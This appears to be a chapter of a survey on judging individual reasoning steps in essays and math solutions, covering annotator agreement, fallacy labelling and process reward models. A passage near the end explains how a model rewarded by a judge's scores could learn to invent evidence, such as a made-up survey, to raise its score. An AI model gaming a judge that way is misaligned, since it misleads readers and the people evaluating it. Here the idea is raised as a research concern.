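Before judging a step in an essay, readers have to find it. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych measured how well people agree about this, using the scheme of major claims, claims and premises described earlier. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.877 for major claims, 0.833 for premises and 0.635 for claims. Raw agreement on major claims was 97.9%, but chance alone would have given about 83%, because most sentences are clearly not the writer's overall position.

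The lower figure for claims makes sense, because a sentence in the middle of an argument, like (2) in the bus passage, can be both a claim and a premise. So two readers could understand the passage the same way and still label that sentence differently.

People also have to say which components support or attack which others. Stab and Gurevych report kappas above 0.7 for these links, high enough, they say, for "tentative conclusions". Other projects found less agreement about how components are related than about the components themselves. In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), which covers 226 Chinese essays, kappa was 0.95 for where units begin and end but 0.68 for the relations between them. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), alpha was 0.81 for components and 0.58 for relations, though some of the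 disagreement about relations comes from disagreement about the components.

So trained annotators can find the pieces of an argument quite reliably, but are somewhat worse at saying how the pieces fit together. This matters for judging steps because an inference is a link between pieces. If one reader takes (5), about people who can't pay, as an answer to the objection in (4), and another takes it as a new reason for (6), they will be judging different steps. These figures don't measure whether the readers thought the links were good.

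### Judging whether an argument is good

Agreement falls further when readers rate an argument's quality. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) scored short arguments from debate websites on 15 dimensions. These included Johnson and Blair's three conditions (acceptability, relevance and sufficiency), clarity, emotional appeal and overall quality.

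They began with a trial in which seven of the researchers scored 20 comments using short definitions. Alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. After discussing the results and refining the guidelines considerably, three annotators scored 320 arguments from 1 to 3. The paper reports alpha for whichever two annotators agreed most on each dimension:

- 0.46 for acceptability, 0.47 for relevance and 0.44 for sufficiency
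- 0.51 for overall quality, the highest value
- 0.27 for whether the argument rebuts the objections one would expect
- 0.26 for emotional appeal, the lowest value

These values would presumably be lower if they covered all three annotators. The trial and the main study also used different texts, scales and groups of people, so we can't credit the whole improvement to better guidelines.

Wachsmuth and colleagues also point out that at least two of the three annotators gave the same score for 87.5% to 98% of the arguments, depending on the dimension. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because three people who pick among three scores at random will produce a majority 78% of the time. All three annotators agreed more often on rebutting objections than on any other dimension (44.7% of the time), yet alpha was nearly the lowest. Most debate posts ignore objections, so the annotators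 could agree often just by giving low scores. The majority score was 1 for 231 of the 304 texts that everyone considered argumentative, and only one text got a 3.

One of their examples, an argument for banning plastic water bottles, shows a further kind of disagreement. The three annotators scored its effectiveness 3, 1 and 2. The one who gave it a 1 also scored it one point lower than the others did on several other dimensions. Perhaps this person saw weaknesses that the others missed, or perhaps all three saw the same weaknesses but had different ideas of what earns a 3.

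Much older research on essay grades found even less agreement. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They graded on a nine-point scale without a shared standard, because the researchers wanted to see how uncontrolled grading differs between people. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 means that their grades rose and fell together exactly and 0 means that they were unrelated.

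A more famous result is that 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades. I put less weight on this because, with 53 readers, a few eccentric ones are enough to spread a paper's grades across most of the scale. The correlation is a better guide to how far two readers of the same essay will agree.

A common scheme seems to help readers agree. In the 2024 corpus of school essays, two annotators reached an alpha of 0.95 on overall quality and 0.77 on relevance, the lowest of the five quality scores. Alpha for relations in the same corpus was much lower, at 0.58. Readers can apparently agree about how good an essay is without agreeing about which sentence supports which, so people who give an essay the same grade may not give its steps the same labels.

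### Fallacies with more than one right label

Looking for fallacies is the closest of these tasks to marking a step wrong. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) compares earlier results, which vary with the task. Annotators who only had to spot personal attacks reached a kappa of 0.79. In a study of political debates with six types of fallacy, alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. When annotators had to identify propaganda techniques in news articles and mark where each began and ended, a related measure called gamma was 0.26, rising to 0.60 after reconciliation.

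Most of these projects treated disagreement as noise, but Helwe and colleagues think some of it is legitimate. In one of their examples, a writer concludes that their favourite candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. One reader might say that there is no causal connection between the two results. Another might say that winning helps a candidate become better known, but that the writer has ignored everything else that affects an election. The readers agree that the inference is bad, and each can defend their label for it.

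Readers sometimes disagree about whether an argument contains a fallacy at all. "Are you for America? Vote for me" is a false dilemma if the reader infers an unstated premise that anyone who votes otherwise is against America. A warning that people will catch Covid-19 if they don't use disinfectant may sound reasonable to one reader, but a reader who believes that the virus doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces may see it as an appeal to fear.

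Helwe and colleagues therefore allow a passage to have several correct labels, one of which can be "no fallacy". They discussed every passage in 200 texts and either settled on one label or kept the alternatives. They kept at least two labels for 65 passages, or 28% by their count.

Helwe and colleagues then gave 20 of the texts to four new people and scored their answers with F1, which falls when someone misses fallacies or reports ones that aren't in the reference labels. On average, these people scored 0.749 for detecting whether there was a fallacy, 0.352 for placing it in one of three broad groups and 0.186 for naming the exact type. Scores were lower when Helwe and colleagues used one participant's answers as the reference for the others, and the best score for naming the exact type was 0.144.

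Accepting more than one answer is a reasonable solution when readers disagree about which fallacy a step commits, because they often still agree that the inference is bad. It is less useful when one of the accepted answers is "no fallacy". If a training set accepts both "correct" and "incorrect" for sentence (6) of the bus passage, a model can't learn from it which label to give.

### What these numbers can tell us together

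These results don't establish that mathematicians agree more than essay readers. Some of the figures fit that conclusion, but agreement was lower for grade-school math solutions (0.25) than for the quality of school essays (0.95). Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement about errors in solutions that already had the right answer, and the second measures agreement about scores for whole essays that may have ranged from very weak to very good. Readers agree more easily about a set of texts when some are obviously better than others.

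The statistics differ as well. A correlation isn't affected by how harsh a reader is, so if one reader always gives two points less than another, their correlation is 1 although they never give the same grade. With alpha, each of those differences would count as disagreement. F1 isn't corrected for chance, and the *ProcessBench* percentages depend on a rule for calling in more experts.

Even if we can't put all the results on one scale, comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because more stays the same. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement falls as the problems get harder. Two essay projects found more agreement about units than about the relations between them, and Helwe and colleagues found that people detect fallacies better than they name them.

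None of the essay studies asked experts to mark every step of an argument correct or incorrect. A proper comparison with mathematics would need the same labels, the same number of readers per step, a similar share of incorrect steps, and the same measure of agreement, calculated before anyone discusses the labels or discards any data.

### Comparing model judges with people

Developers usually test whether a model can replace human readers by checking whether it gives the same labels. For mathematics, we can use the results on *Hard2Verify* to calculate kappa between a model and the reviewed human labels. GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 63% of steps, but its kappa was only about 0.14 because it approved nearly every step. GPT-5 matched 88% of labels, with a kappa of about 0.74.

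Like people, GPT-5 was worse at locating an error than at detecting that a solution contained one. When it labelled every step, it flagged 94% of the solutions that contained an error. When Pandit and colleagues instead asked it for the first faulty step, it picked the right one in 63% of those solutions.

In prose, we need to know how well people do before we can say whether a model does badly. Helwe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which scored 0.138 for naming the exact fallacy. This looks hopeless until we see that people averaged 0.186. (The people labelled only 20 of the 200 texts, and GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the numbers themselves are now of historical interest.)

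Disagreement between readers limits how closely any judge can match one of them, as the essay grades collected by Diederich and colleagues show. Suppose two readers correlate at 0.31, and each grade is the sum of a judgement that all readers share and independent noise. Then a judge who knew the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with any one reader at only $\sqrt{0.31}$, or about 0.56. So a model that correlates at 0.5 with individual readers might be close to the best possible.

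The same model would need to do much better if it were compared with an average of many readers' grades. Averaging the grades of all 53 readers cancels most of the noise, and the result should correlate at about 0.96 with the average from another 53 readers of the same kind. "The model agrees with people" could therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether the model is compared with one person or many. Even a stable average can be wrong, because averaging keeps any prejudice the readers share.

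### Careless labels and reasonable disagreement

Agreement coefficients count disagreements the same way whether they are careless or reasonable. Suppose one reader approves sentence (6), that the city should abolish fares, and another rejects it. The second reader may have been tired and missed (5), or one may care more about poverty and the other about congestion. A label is careless if the reader would withdraw it after looking at the text again. The disagreement is reasonable if each reader can give a good reason for their label and stands by it after hearing the other's reason.

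Diederich and colleagues tried to separate differences in standards from random error by looking for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or individual taste. Much of the rest was common agreement about which papers were good, and five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. Carelessness wouldn't produce stable groups, but similar patterns can appear by chance. In an earlier study with 20 readers and 38 essays, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance. A researcher who finds such groups should check that the same readers still group together on new essays.

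Another test is to have readers label the same steps again a few weeks later. If two readers share a standard and differ only because of random slips, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier labels. If each repeats 95% of their own labels but they agree with each other on only 75%, slips can't explain most of their disagreement. The disagreement may still be unreasonable, because a reader who misunderstands a theorem, or knows nothing about transport, may make the same mistake both times.

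The study should therefore also ask readers for their reasons. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two for legitimate mathematical reasons. Judging by their verdicts alone, the other four would seem to have understood the problem. In the bus passage, two readers might both reject (3), one because the new passengers may not own cars and the other because she thinks buses are always empty.

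Once readers have given their reasons, they can read each other's and privately decide whether to change their labels. Privacy matters because in a group discussion people may give way to whoever is most confident or senior. The rise in agreement from 0.26 to 0.60 in the propaganda study could mean that the annotators corrected their slips or that some stopped arguing. Each reader could also say whether a competent colleague could defend the opposite label, since the mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study seemed to know when this was likely.

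For essays, the most direct test may be to change the text. Researchers could give one group of readers the bus passage as it is, give a similar group a version that adds, "The city's top priority should be that nobody is too poor to take the bus," and ask both whether (6) follows from what the writer has said. If readers in the second group agree with one another much more than those in the first, the first group was probably assuming different premises. If the second group is just as divided, the readers' reasons should show whether they are making mistakes or disagree about something else, such as whether free passes for poor residents would achieve that goal.

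## Can a step count as correct because of where it leads?

Two readers may disagree about whether sentence (5) of the bus passage answers the objection in (4) but still give the finished essay the same grade. If people find whole responses easier to judge than steps, we could call a step good when it tends to lead to a good response. In mathematics this takes only an answer key and a lot of computing, so many developers now label steps this way instead of paying people to read them.

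Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, give a clear version of the definition. The value of a prefix is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem $x$ and the steps so far:

$$V(x, s_{1:t}) = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The probability of reaching the correct answer from a prefix depends on which model writes the rest of the solution. A strong model may succeed nine times in ten from a prefix that leaves a weaker model stuck. So a prefix has a value only relative to a particular model.

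### Estimating the value by sampling

We estimate this probability by having the model continue from the prefix $N$ times. If $K$ of the continuations reach the right answer, the estimate is $K/N$.

In the earlier fraction problem, the numerator is 14. Suppose a small model has written $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, and 12 of 16 continuations from there end in 14. The model then adds a line, and only 4 of 16 continuations from the longer prefix end in 14. The step lowered the estimated value from 0.75 to 0.25, a change of −0.5.

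With 16 continuations from each prefix, if the true values are 0.75 and 0.25, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between them has one of about 0.15. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop of 0.5, but it could easily hide a real change of 0.1 or make one appear when there is none. We would need about 150 continuations from each prefix to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.05. Li and colleagues object that standard training treats $K/N$ as exact. Their reward model also predicts how far to trust each of its scores. When they used this model to pick the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model.

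Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, turned these counts into training labels. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimate it in two ways:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}$$

The line that lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.25 gets a soft label of 0.25. Its hard label is 1, the same as the previous line's, because at least one continuation still succeeded.

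Hard labels also become more lenient as $N$ grows. Suppose a model reaches the right answer from a certain bad step one time in 20. The chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 19% with four continuations, 34% with eight and 56% with 16. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels got closer to the human ones as $N$ grew, though reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

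The labels also depended on the model that wrote the continuations. Larger models gave better labels, and labels were markedly worse when the model hadn't been trained on the problems the 160 steps came from. If the label is supposed to describe the step, it shouldn't vary this way, because a line of arithmetic is right or wrong regardless of the model's training.

The labels worked well as rewards, however. Wang and colleagues used them in reinforcement learning and raised a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. An outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%.

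### True steps that hurt and false steps that do no harm

The line that cost the small model half its value could be this one:

$$x = 0.4\,(3x-7)$$

The line is correct, because 2/5 is 0.4, but the small model handles decimals badly and usually goes wrong in the lines that follow. A person checking the line would approve it, even though its low value makes it look like a serious mistake.

Now suppose a more careful model, which always tests its answers, fails to double the 7 and writes $5x = 6x - 7$. This gives $x = 7$, which makes the fraction 7/14 instead of 2/5, so the model goes back, finds the slip and ends with 14. All 16 continuations from before the false line succeed, and so do all 16 from after it. The change in value is therefore 0, and the false line's hard and soft labels are both 1.

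Sampling more continuations wouldn't help in either case, because the estimates of where each step leads are already right. The person checking the line would want to know whether the line itself is correct.

Wang and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded outcome. This is reasonable, but their labels record only whether the outcome is correct, so steps containing two errors that cancel out also get credit.

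### Progress, and who should measure it

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, accept that value and correctness differ, and they don't think process rewards should mainly measure correctness. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find a solution. They want step rewards to help the model find right answers, and they argue that the reward should be the change in value, which they call progress.

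The value after a step, meaning the chance of success from that point, is a misleading measure of the step because it also depends on everything before it. In one of the paper's examples, a search can keep only some of its partial solutions. One candidate step starts from a promising position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another starts from a worse position and raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks the results by value keeps the first step and drops the second, because the first still ends with a higher chance of success.

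They measure progress under a separate model, the prover, written $\mu$:

$$A^\mu_t = V^\mu(x, s_{1:t}) - V^\mu(x, s_{1:t-1})$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and the reward for a step combines its value under $\pi$ with its progress under $\mu$:

$$V^\pi(x, s_{1:t}) + \alpha A^\mu_t$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight given to progress. Using $\pi$ as its own prover would add nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers already pushes a model towards steps that raise its own success rate.

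A much stronger prover doesn't help either. If it can solve the problem from any prefix, every step, even a bad one, has a progress of about 0. Progress is also about 0 with a very weak prover, because it fails from every prefix. A useful prover succeeds after some of $\pi$'s steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than $\pi$.

Setlur and colleagues get suitable provers by letting a model try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a perfect checker picks the best, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3. With four attempts, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a larger gain than with one attempt. With 64 attempts, the rate was already 0.999 before the step, so the step can barely raise it.

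Rewarding progress works better than rewarding value when a step gets nowhere. If a model restates the question, a strong prover's value stays high, so a reward based on value gives the step credit even though it adds nothing, while a reward based on progress gives it 0. But the false line $5x = 6x - 7$ also gets 0 if the prover always recovers from it, so a reward for progress doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmless remarks.

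A search guided by rewards for progress was more than 8% more accurate than reranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress produced a gain of more than 6% over outcome rewards, and the model needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These results are good evidence that rewarding progress is useful. They don't bear on whether steps that make progress are correct, and Setlur and colleagues don't claim that they are.

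### Do these labels find the wrong steps?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, first tried to train a good process reward model from sampled continuations, with disappointing results. They then compared labels from sampled continuations, labels from a language model asked to judge each step, and the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. They tested the resulting models on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first faulty step, and on choosing the best of eight solutions, where only the final answer counts. The *ProcessBench* score is an F1 that balances finding the error in faulty solutions against approving sound ones.

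| Source of labels | Solutions used | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests, as we should expect if models learn to predict success from sampled continuations and to recognise mistakes from human labels. The differences in the last column are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight solutions did better than any of the three, at 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are much larger. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differed, not the solutions.

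On one set of olympiad problems, the model trained on sampled continuations approved only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on a language model's judgements approved 97.1%. A likely reason is that few continuations succeed on a hard problem, even after a correct step, so correct steps often looked bad. On grade-school problems, where a failed continuation is a better sign of a mistake, sampled continuations gave the best results of the three.

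For the opposite failure, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 259 solutions in the hardest set that had a right answer but a faulty step. A model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the faulty step in 1.2% of them, and the same base model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. Both rates are low, but the first model missed nearly every case in which a step's value differed from its correctness.

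They conclude that a process reward model should evaluate the current step, while a value model predicts the eventual outcome, and that the two need different treatment. For example, multiplying the scores of separate steps makes sense if each score is the probability that the step is correct, but multiplying values does not. A solution whose prefixes have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 has reached the right answer, yet the product is 0.125. For models trained on sampled continuations, using the score of the last step worked best.

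Sampling was still useful as a check on the judging model. Keeping only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the location of the error left 40% of the data, and a model trained on that 40% found errors about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compared value with progress directly, and added a method that needs no continuations. They look at how a step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer $A$ and to $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

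$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid x, s)}{p(A \mid x)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid x, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid x)}$$

Suppose a step in the fraction problem doubles the probability of the correct answer, 14, and halves the probability of 7, the only wrong answer considered. The reward is $\log 2 - \log 0.5$, or about 1.39. A step that changes neither probability gets 0.

They labelled the same 80,000 solutions in each way and trained a small reward model on each set of labels. *PRMBench*, a second test, covers nine kinds of fault, including redundancy and inconsistency.

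| Source of labels | *ProcessBench* (F1) | *PRMBench* | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 27.7 | 38.8 | 1.00 |
| Value plus progress under a prover | 36.6 | 49.6 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 34.6 | 58.8 | 0.16 |
| Sampling for the first step, mutual information after it | 36.8 | 60.7 | 0.30 |

So the change in value that a step makes is a better guide to mistakes than the value itself, at least here, but the advantage depends on the measure. When Lee and colleagues tested how often the models ranked a correct step above an incorrect one on competition problems, the three basic methods scored nearly the same (0.759, 0.757 and 0.765, where guessing would give 0.5).

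When the reward counted only the rise in the probability of the right answer and ignored the wrong answers, the ranking score fell to 0.419, which is worse than guessing. This result suggests that steps often make the right answer look more likely without being sound.

### Replacing the answer key with a reward model

An essay has no final answer to compare with a key, but a trained reward model can score it. A different group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenPRM*, use such scores to extend the idea of value to open-ended requests. They build a tree for each request in three stages:

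1. Have language models write 64 responses.
2. Cut the responses into sentences, and merge sentences from different responses if they differ by only a few edits. Responses that begin in the same way then share a branch until they part.
3. Score each whole response with existing outcome reward models, and give each sentence the average score of all the responses that pass through it.

Suppose the tree contains four essays on bus fares. Two open with "Fares keep poor residents off the buses" and score 0.8 and 0.6. Two open with "Free buses would cost the city a great deal" and score 0.5 and 0.3. Each opening gets the average score of its essays, 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and the new reward model learns to prefer the first.

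For the opening sentence, this works much like sampling continuations, because the essays that share it are a sample of where it leads. Further down the tree, few responses share a branch, so the averages become noisy. A loose merging threshold would also treat "Free buses would carry more people" and "Free buses would not carry more people" as the same step, because they differ by only one short word.

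The method improved existing reward models. InternRM, for example, rose from 87.6 to 91.1 on *RewardBench*, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Training it on pairs of whole responses instead gave 88.4, so most of the gain seems to have come from the trees. The method also made InternRM better at judging steps in mathematics, raising its score from 61.0 to 68.1 on a test built from the human labels of Lightman and colleagues.

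Zhang and colleagues note that there are no established benchmarks for process-based reward models. *RewardBench* compares whole responses, and the only test of steps was in mathematics, so these results don't show that the preferred sentences in essays were better supported or more often true.

The leaves of the tree also inherit the tastes of the model that scores them. InternRM's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the length of the response. If a judge likes long essays, a sentence that opens up a long digression will have a high value. (After training on the trees, the correlation was only 0.05, which is encouraging, though it is hard to say why the trees would remove a preference that had helped to label them.)

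### Comparing with a reference chain of reasoning

Some questions have a correct answer that people can word in many ways, so a program can't check a response by requiring it to match a reference answer exactly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, use the probability of the reference answer instead. They give the model a question and its answer, and have it write several chains of reasoning. The chain that makes the reference answer most probable becomes the reference chain for that question.

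The model then tries the question without seeing the answer. For each step except the last, Zhong and colleagues ask how much the prefix $p_i$ helps the model to predict the rest of the reference chain:

$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi(c_{t:} \mid x, p_i) - \log \pi(c_{t:} \mid x, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

Here $c_{t:}$ is the reference chain from step $t$ onwards, and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the prefix with its content hidden. The subtraction stops a prefix from getting credit for an ending that was easy to predict anyway. For the last step, the reward is the log probability of the reference answer. Later steps count for more, so that the model can explore at the start.

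In one example, two attempts both end in the wrong answer. One looks up the wrong dates and scores 0.12 for that step, while the other begins with the right facts and scores 0.87. These scores are more informative than marking both attempts wrong. The method uses them as rewards only when every attempt at a question has failed. On a set of reading comprehension questions, the rewards raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 70.7%.

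The reference answers were at most 50 characters long, much shorter than an essay. If the reference were an essay that defends free buses by discussing traffic, a good argument about faster boarding would barely raise the probability of the reference's sentences, so it would score badly.

Even on short answers, the scores depended on which model judged them. Zhong and colleagues tested a rival to P2S whose training reward came from a small model that checks answers. On medical questions, that model marked 27.45% of the rival's answers correct, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 19.18% and GPT-4o 17.20%. The rival scored above P2S under the small checker, but P2S ranked first under both larger models. A step that led to answers only the small checker accepted would have had a high value under that checker and a low value under the others.

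### Passing a final score back to a plan

Larger steps, such as the outline of a long piece of writing, can also be judged by where they lead. If several drafts follow the same outline, their average score estimates the outline's value. This gives a sensible meaning to calling a plan good, even though it is hard to call a plan correct or incorrect.

*LongDPO* (2025) applies tree search to long texts. At each point the model writes four possible next passages, up to four levels deep, and a larger model scores the text. In this kind of search, scores from further down the tree update the estimates for the earlier passages that led to them. Pairs of better and worse passages then serve as training data. A passage can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so one step could hold the whole bus passage many times over. From a label on that much text, a model can learn that one section of a report worked better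 than another, but not which inference in the weaker section failed.

It is also unclear how much a plan contributes to the finished text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) tested seven ways of producing long texts, including SuperWriter, which was the strongest overall at outlining. In one of the three settings, SuperWriter's texts had the highest average on one set of quality scores, at 6.83. On the other set, they scored 6.94, which was 0.23 below a baseline that wrote without a plan. So whether planning helped depended on which set of scores was used. Planning can also improve when only the finished text is scored, as *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) found when a model trained this way learned to plan at greater length.

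### The same concession under different judges

For an essay we can replace the probability of a correct answer with the expected score from a judge $J$:

$$V_{\pi,J}(x, s_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_{1:t})}\big[J(y)\big]$$

The formula averages the scores that $J$ would give to the essays $y$ that model $\pi$ might write from this prefix.

Judging a step by where it leads is attractive because it applies to moves that aren't claims. A definition is neither true nor false, but it may lead to clearer essays. A concession like (4), that some people would spend the money on extra buses, is worth making only if something good follows, and the average reflects what might follow.

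But consider what (4) is worth in practice. Suppose a model has written sentences (1) to (3), and we have it finish the essay 16 times with (4) and 16 times without being told what to write next. An examiner who likes to see objections answered passes some of these essays. So does a campaign organiser who wants a leaflet for supporters and thinks that mentioning extra buses gives ground to the other side. Here are some invented but plausible results:

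| Who finishes the essay | Who judges it | Passes before (4) | Passes after (4) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model | The examiner | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 | +0.25 |
| A strong model | The organiser | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | −0.25 |
| A model that raises objections and forgets to answer them | The examiner | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 | −0.25 |

The sentence is the same in every row. In the first two rows the essays are also the same, and only the judge differs. The concession's value also depends on the audience the examiner imagines. It probably gains value if she pictures the finance committee, whose members will think of extra buses anyway, and may lose some if she pictures a meeting of people who have never considered the idea.

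One could reply that the value is well defined once we fix the model, the judge and the audience. Someone training a model to write for a known audience may want exactly that. A standard of correctness can still depend on an audience, since whether a premise is acceptable also depends on who is listening.

Dependence on the model is harder to accept. Someone reading a finished essay can see whether the actual sentence (5) answers the objection, and she doesn't care how often some model would have written a worse reply. The value of (4) helps a writer who has just written it decide whether to keep it, but the reader learns very little from it.

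A false step in an essay can also persuade the judge directly, which seems the most serious difference from mathematics. The judge reads the steps, whereas a false line in the fraction problem affects the outcome only by changing the final number, which is compared with an answer key. Suppose the writer adds an invented claim: "A survey in the next town found that most of the new passengers used to drive." This fills the gap between more passengers and fewer cars, and a judge who can't check it will probably give the essay a higher score. The invention then has a positive change in value, while a false step in mathematics from which the model always recovers has a change of 0. A model trained on such values would learn to invent more surveys. A debate may be somewhat safer if an opponent has the time and knowledge to expose the invention, but then its value depends on the opponent as well.

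A better judge would help. Because judges disagree, it also makes sense to use several, so that one person's tastes don't decide the label, although a whole panel can miss the same invented survey. Value would match correctness in essays only if the judge gave low scores to essays with bad steps, even when those essays read well and reach a sensible conclusion. To do that, the judge would have to notice the invented survey, and could then mark that sentence directly.

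## Can a step count as correct because earlier text supports it?

A reader could question the invented survey of drivers without knowing how the essay ends, because no earlier sentence mentions a survey and the writer cites no source. This suggests another definition, in which a step is correct if earlier steps or evidence the writer cites support it. We can apply this definition without an answer key or the finished essay, but we have to say what support is and how to treat claims that nothing earlier supports or contradicts. Published versions of the definition treat such claims very differently.

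### Support inside a step and support from outside

*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) divides each step into claims, usually one conclusion and some premises. It counts a step as correct if the premises entail the conclusion and the conclusion doesn't contradict the question or any earlier conclusion. In one example from a model, the premise is that gravity causes orbits, and the conclusion is that gravity causes the Moon to orbit the Earth. The paper counts this inference as incorrect because it needs the further premise that the Moon orbits the Earth, which most readers would supply without noticing.

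For this reason they also offer a looser measure, based on how much easier the premises make it for a language model to produce the conclusion:

$$\log p(\text{conclusion} \mid \text{premises}) - \log p(\text{conclusion})$$

If the premises raise the probability of the conclusion from 0.05 to 0.4, the score is log 8, or about 2.1, so a step can score well even if it is missing a premise.

But neither measure checks the premises inside the step. Suppose the writer of the bus passage adds, "Most of the new passengers used to drive, so there will be fewer cars." The conclusion follows well enough from the premise and contradicts nothing earlier, so the step passes both measures even if the writer made up the premise.

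Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) separate facts from inferences in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains language models' answers to questions that need general knowledge. Annotators decided whether each step was relevant to the question, and whether it introduced an outside fact, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both. They checked the facts against Wikipedia passages. They checked the inferences against the earlier steps, assuming all the facts were right. For instance, one answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct.

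This separation helps with essays. In the bus passage, (1) is the factual claim that fares keep poor residents off the buses, which a travel survey might support. From this, (2) is the inference that free buses would carry more people. A marker could accept the inference and still ask for the survey.

In the main part of the dataset, 87.5% of the inferences were correct, but the Wikipedia passages fully supported only 43.8% of the steps that brought in facts. Jacovi and colleagues looked closely at 40 unsupported steps and found that only 19 were factually wrong. For 13 of the others, the passages were relevant, but a reader needed more knowledge to connect them to the claim.

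Annotators also found it hard to recognise support. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Jacovi and colleagues put 18% of the answers in a separate set because the five annotators reached no majority on the label for at least one step. The answers were short, averaging between three and five steps, and the questions were much narrower than whether a city should abolish fares.

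### Which earlier steps does a step depend on?

A marker who checks a step against everything before it may miss an error because so much of that text is irrelevant. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) therefore link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A model finds these links and then checks each step against its premises alone.

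The links also help in judging steps that come after a mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, and an accumulation error if it is sound but one of its premises is wrong. The pupil who forgot to multiply the 2 would have a native error in line 1 and accumulation errors in lines 2 and 3. Once a model has checked the individual steps, a program can find the accumulation errors by following the links.

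A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was tested on faulty solutions to grade-school problems. It recognised 12% of accumulation errors when it had all the earlier text, and 57.5% when it worked from the premises it had found. Its accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.3% on native errors but fell from 96.8% to 88.8% on correct steps. Another model, o1-preview, wrote the reference labels for these tests. The researchers checked 71 of its annotations by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels.

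The definition of a premise suits algebra better than argument. In the murder case described earlier, the witness, the bullet and the threat together make guilt likely. Removing the threat weakens the case but doesn't destroy it, so it is hard to say whether the threat belongs to the smallest set. An essay may also give two independent reasons for the same conclusion, each sufficient alone. The conclusion then has two smallest sets, and a marker who finds a flaw in one hasn't refuted it.

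Support that comes in degrees needs a different calculation. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, judge each claim from the earlier claims that have themselves held up. If an earlier claim is doubtful, they average over the cases where it is available as a premise and the cases where it isn't:

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{E}\big(C(\alpha), C_k\big)\,\Pr[\alpha]$$

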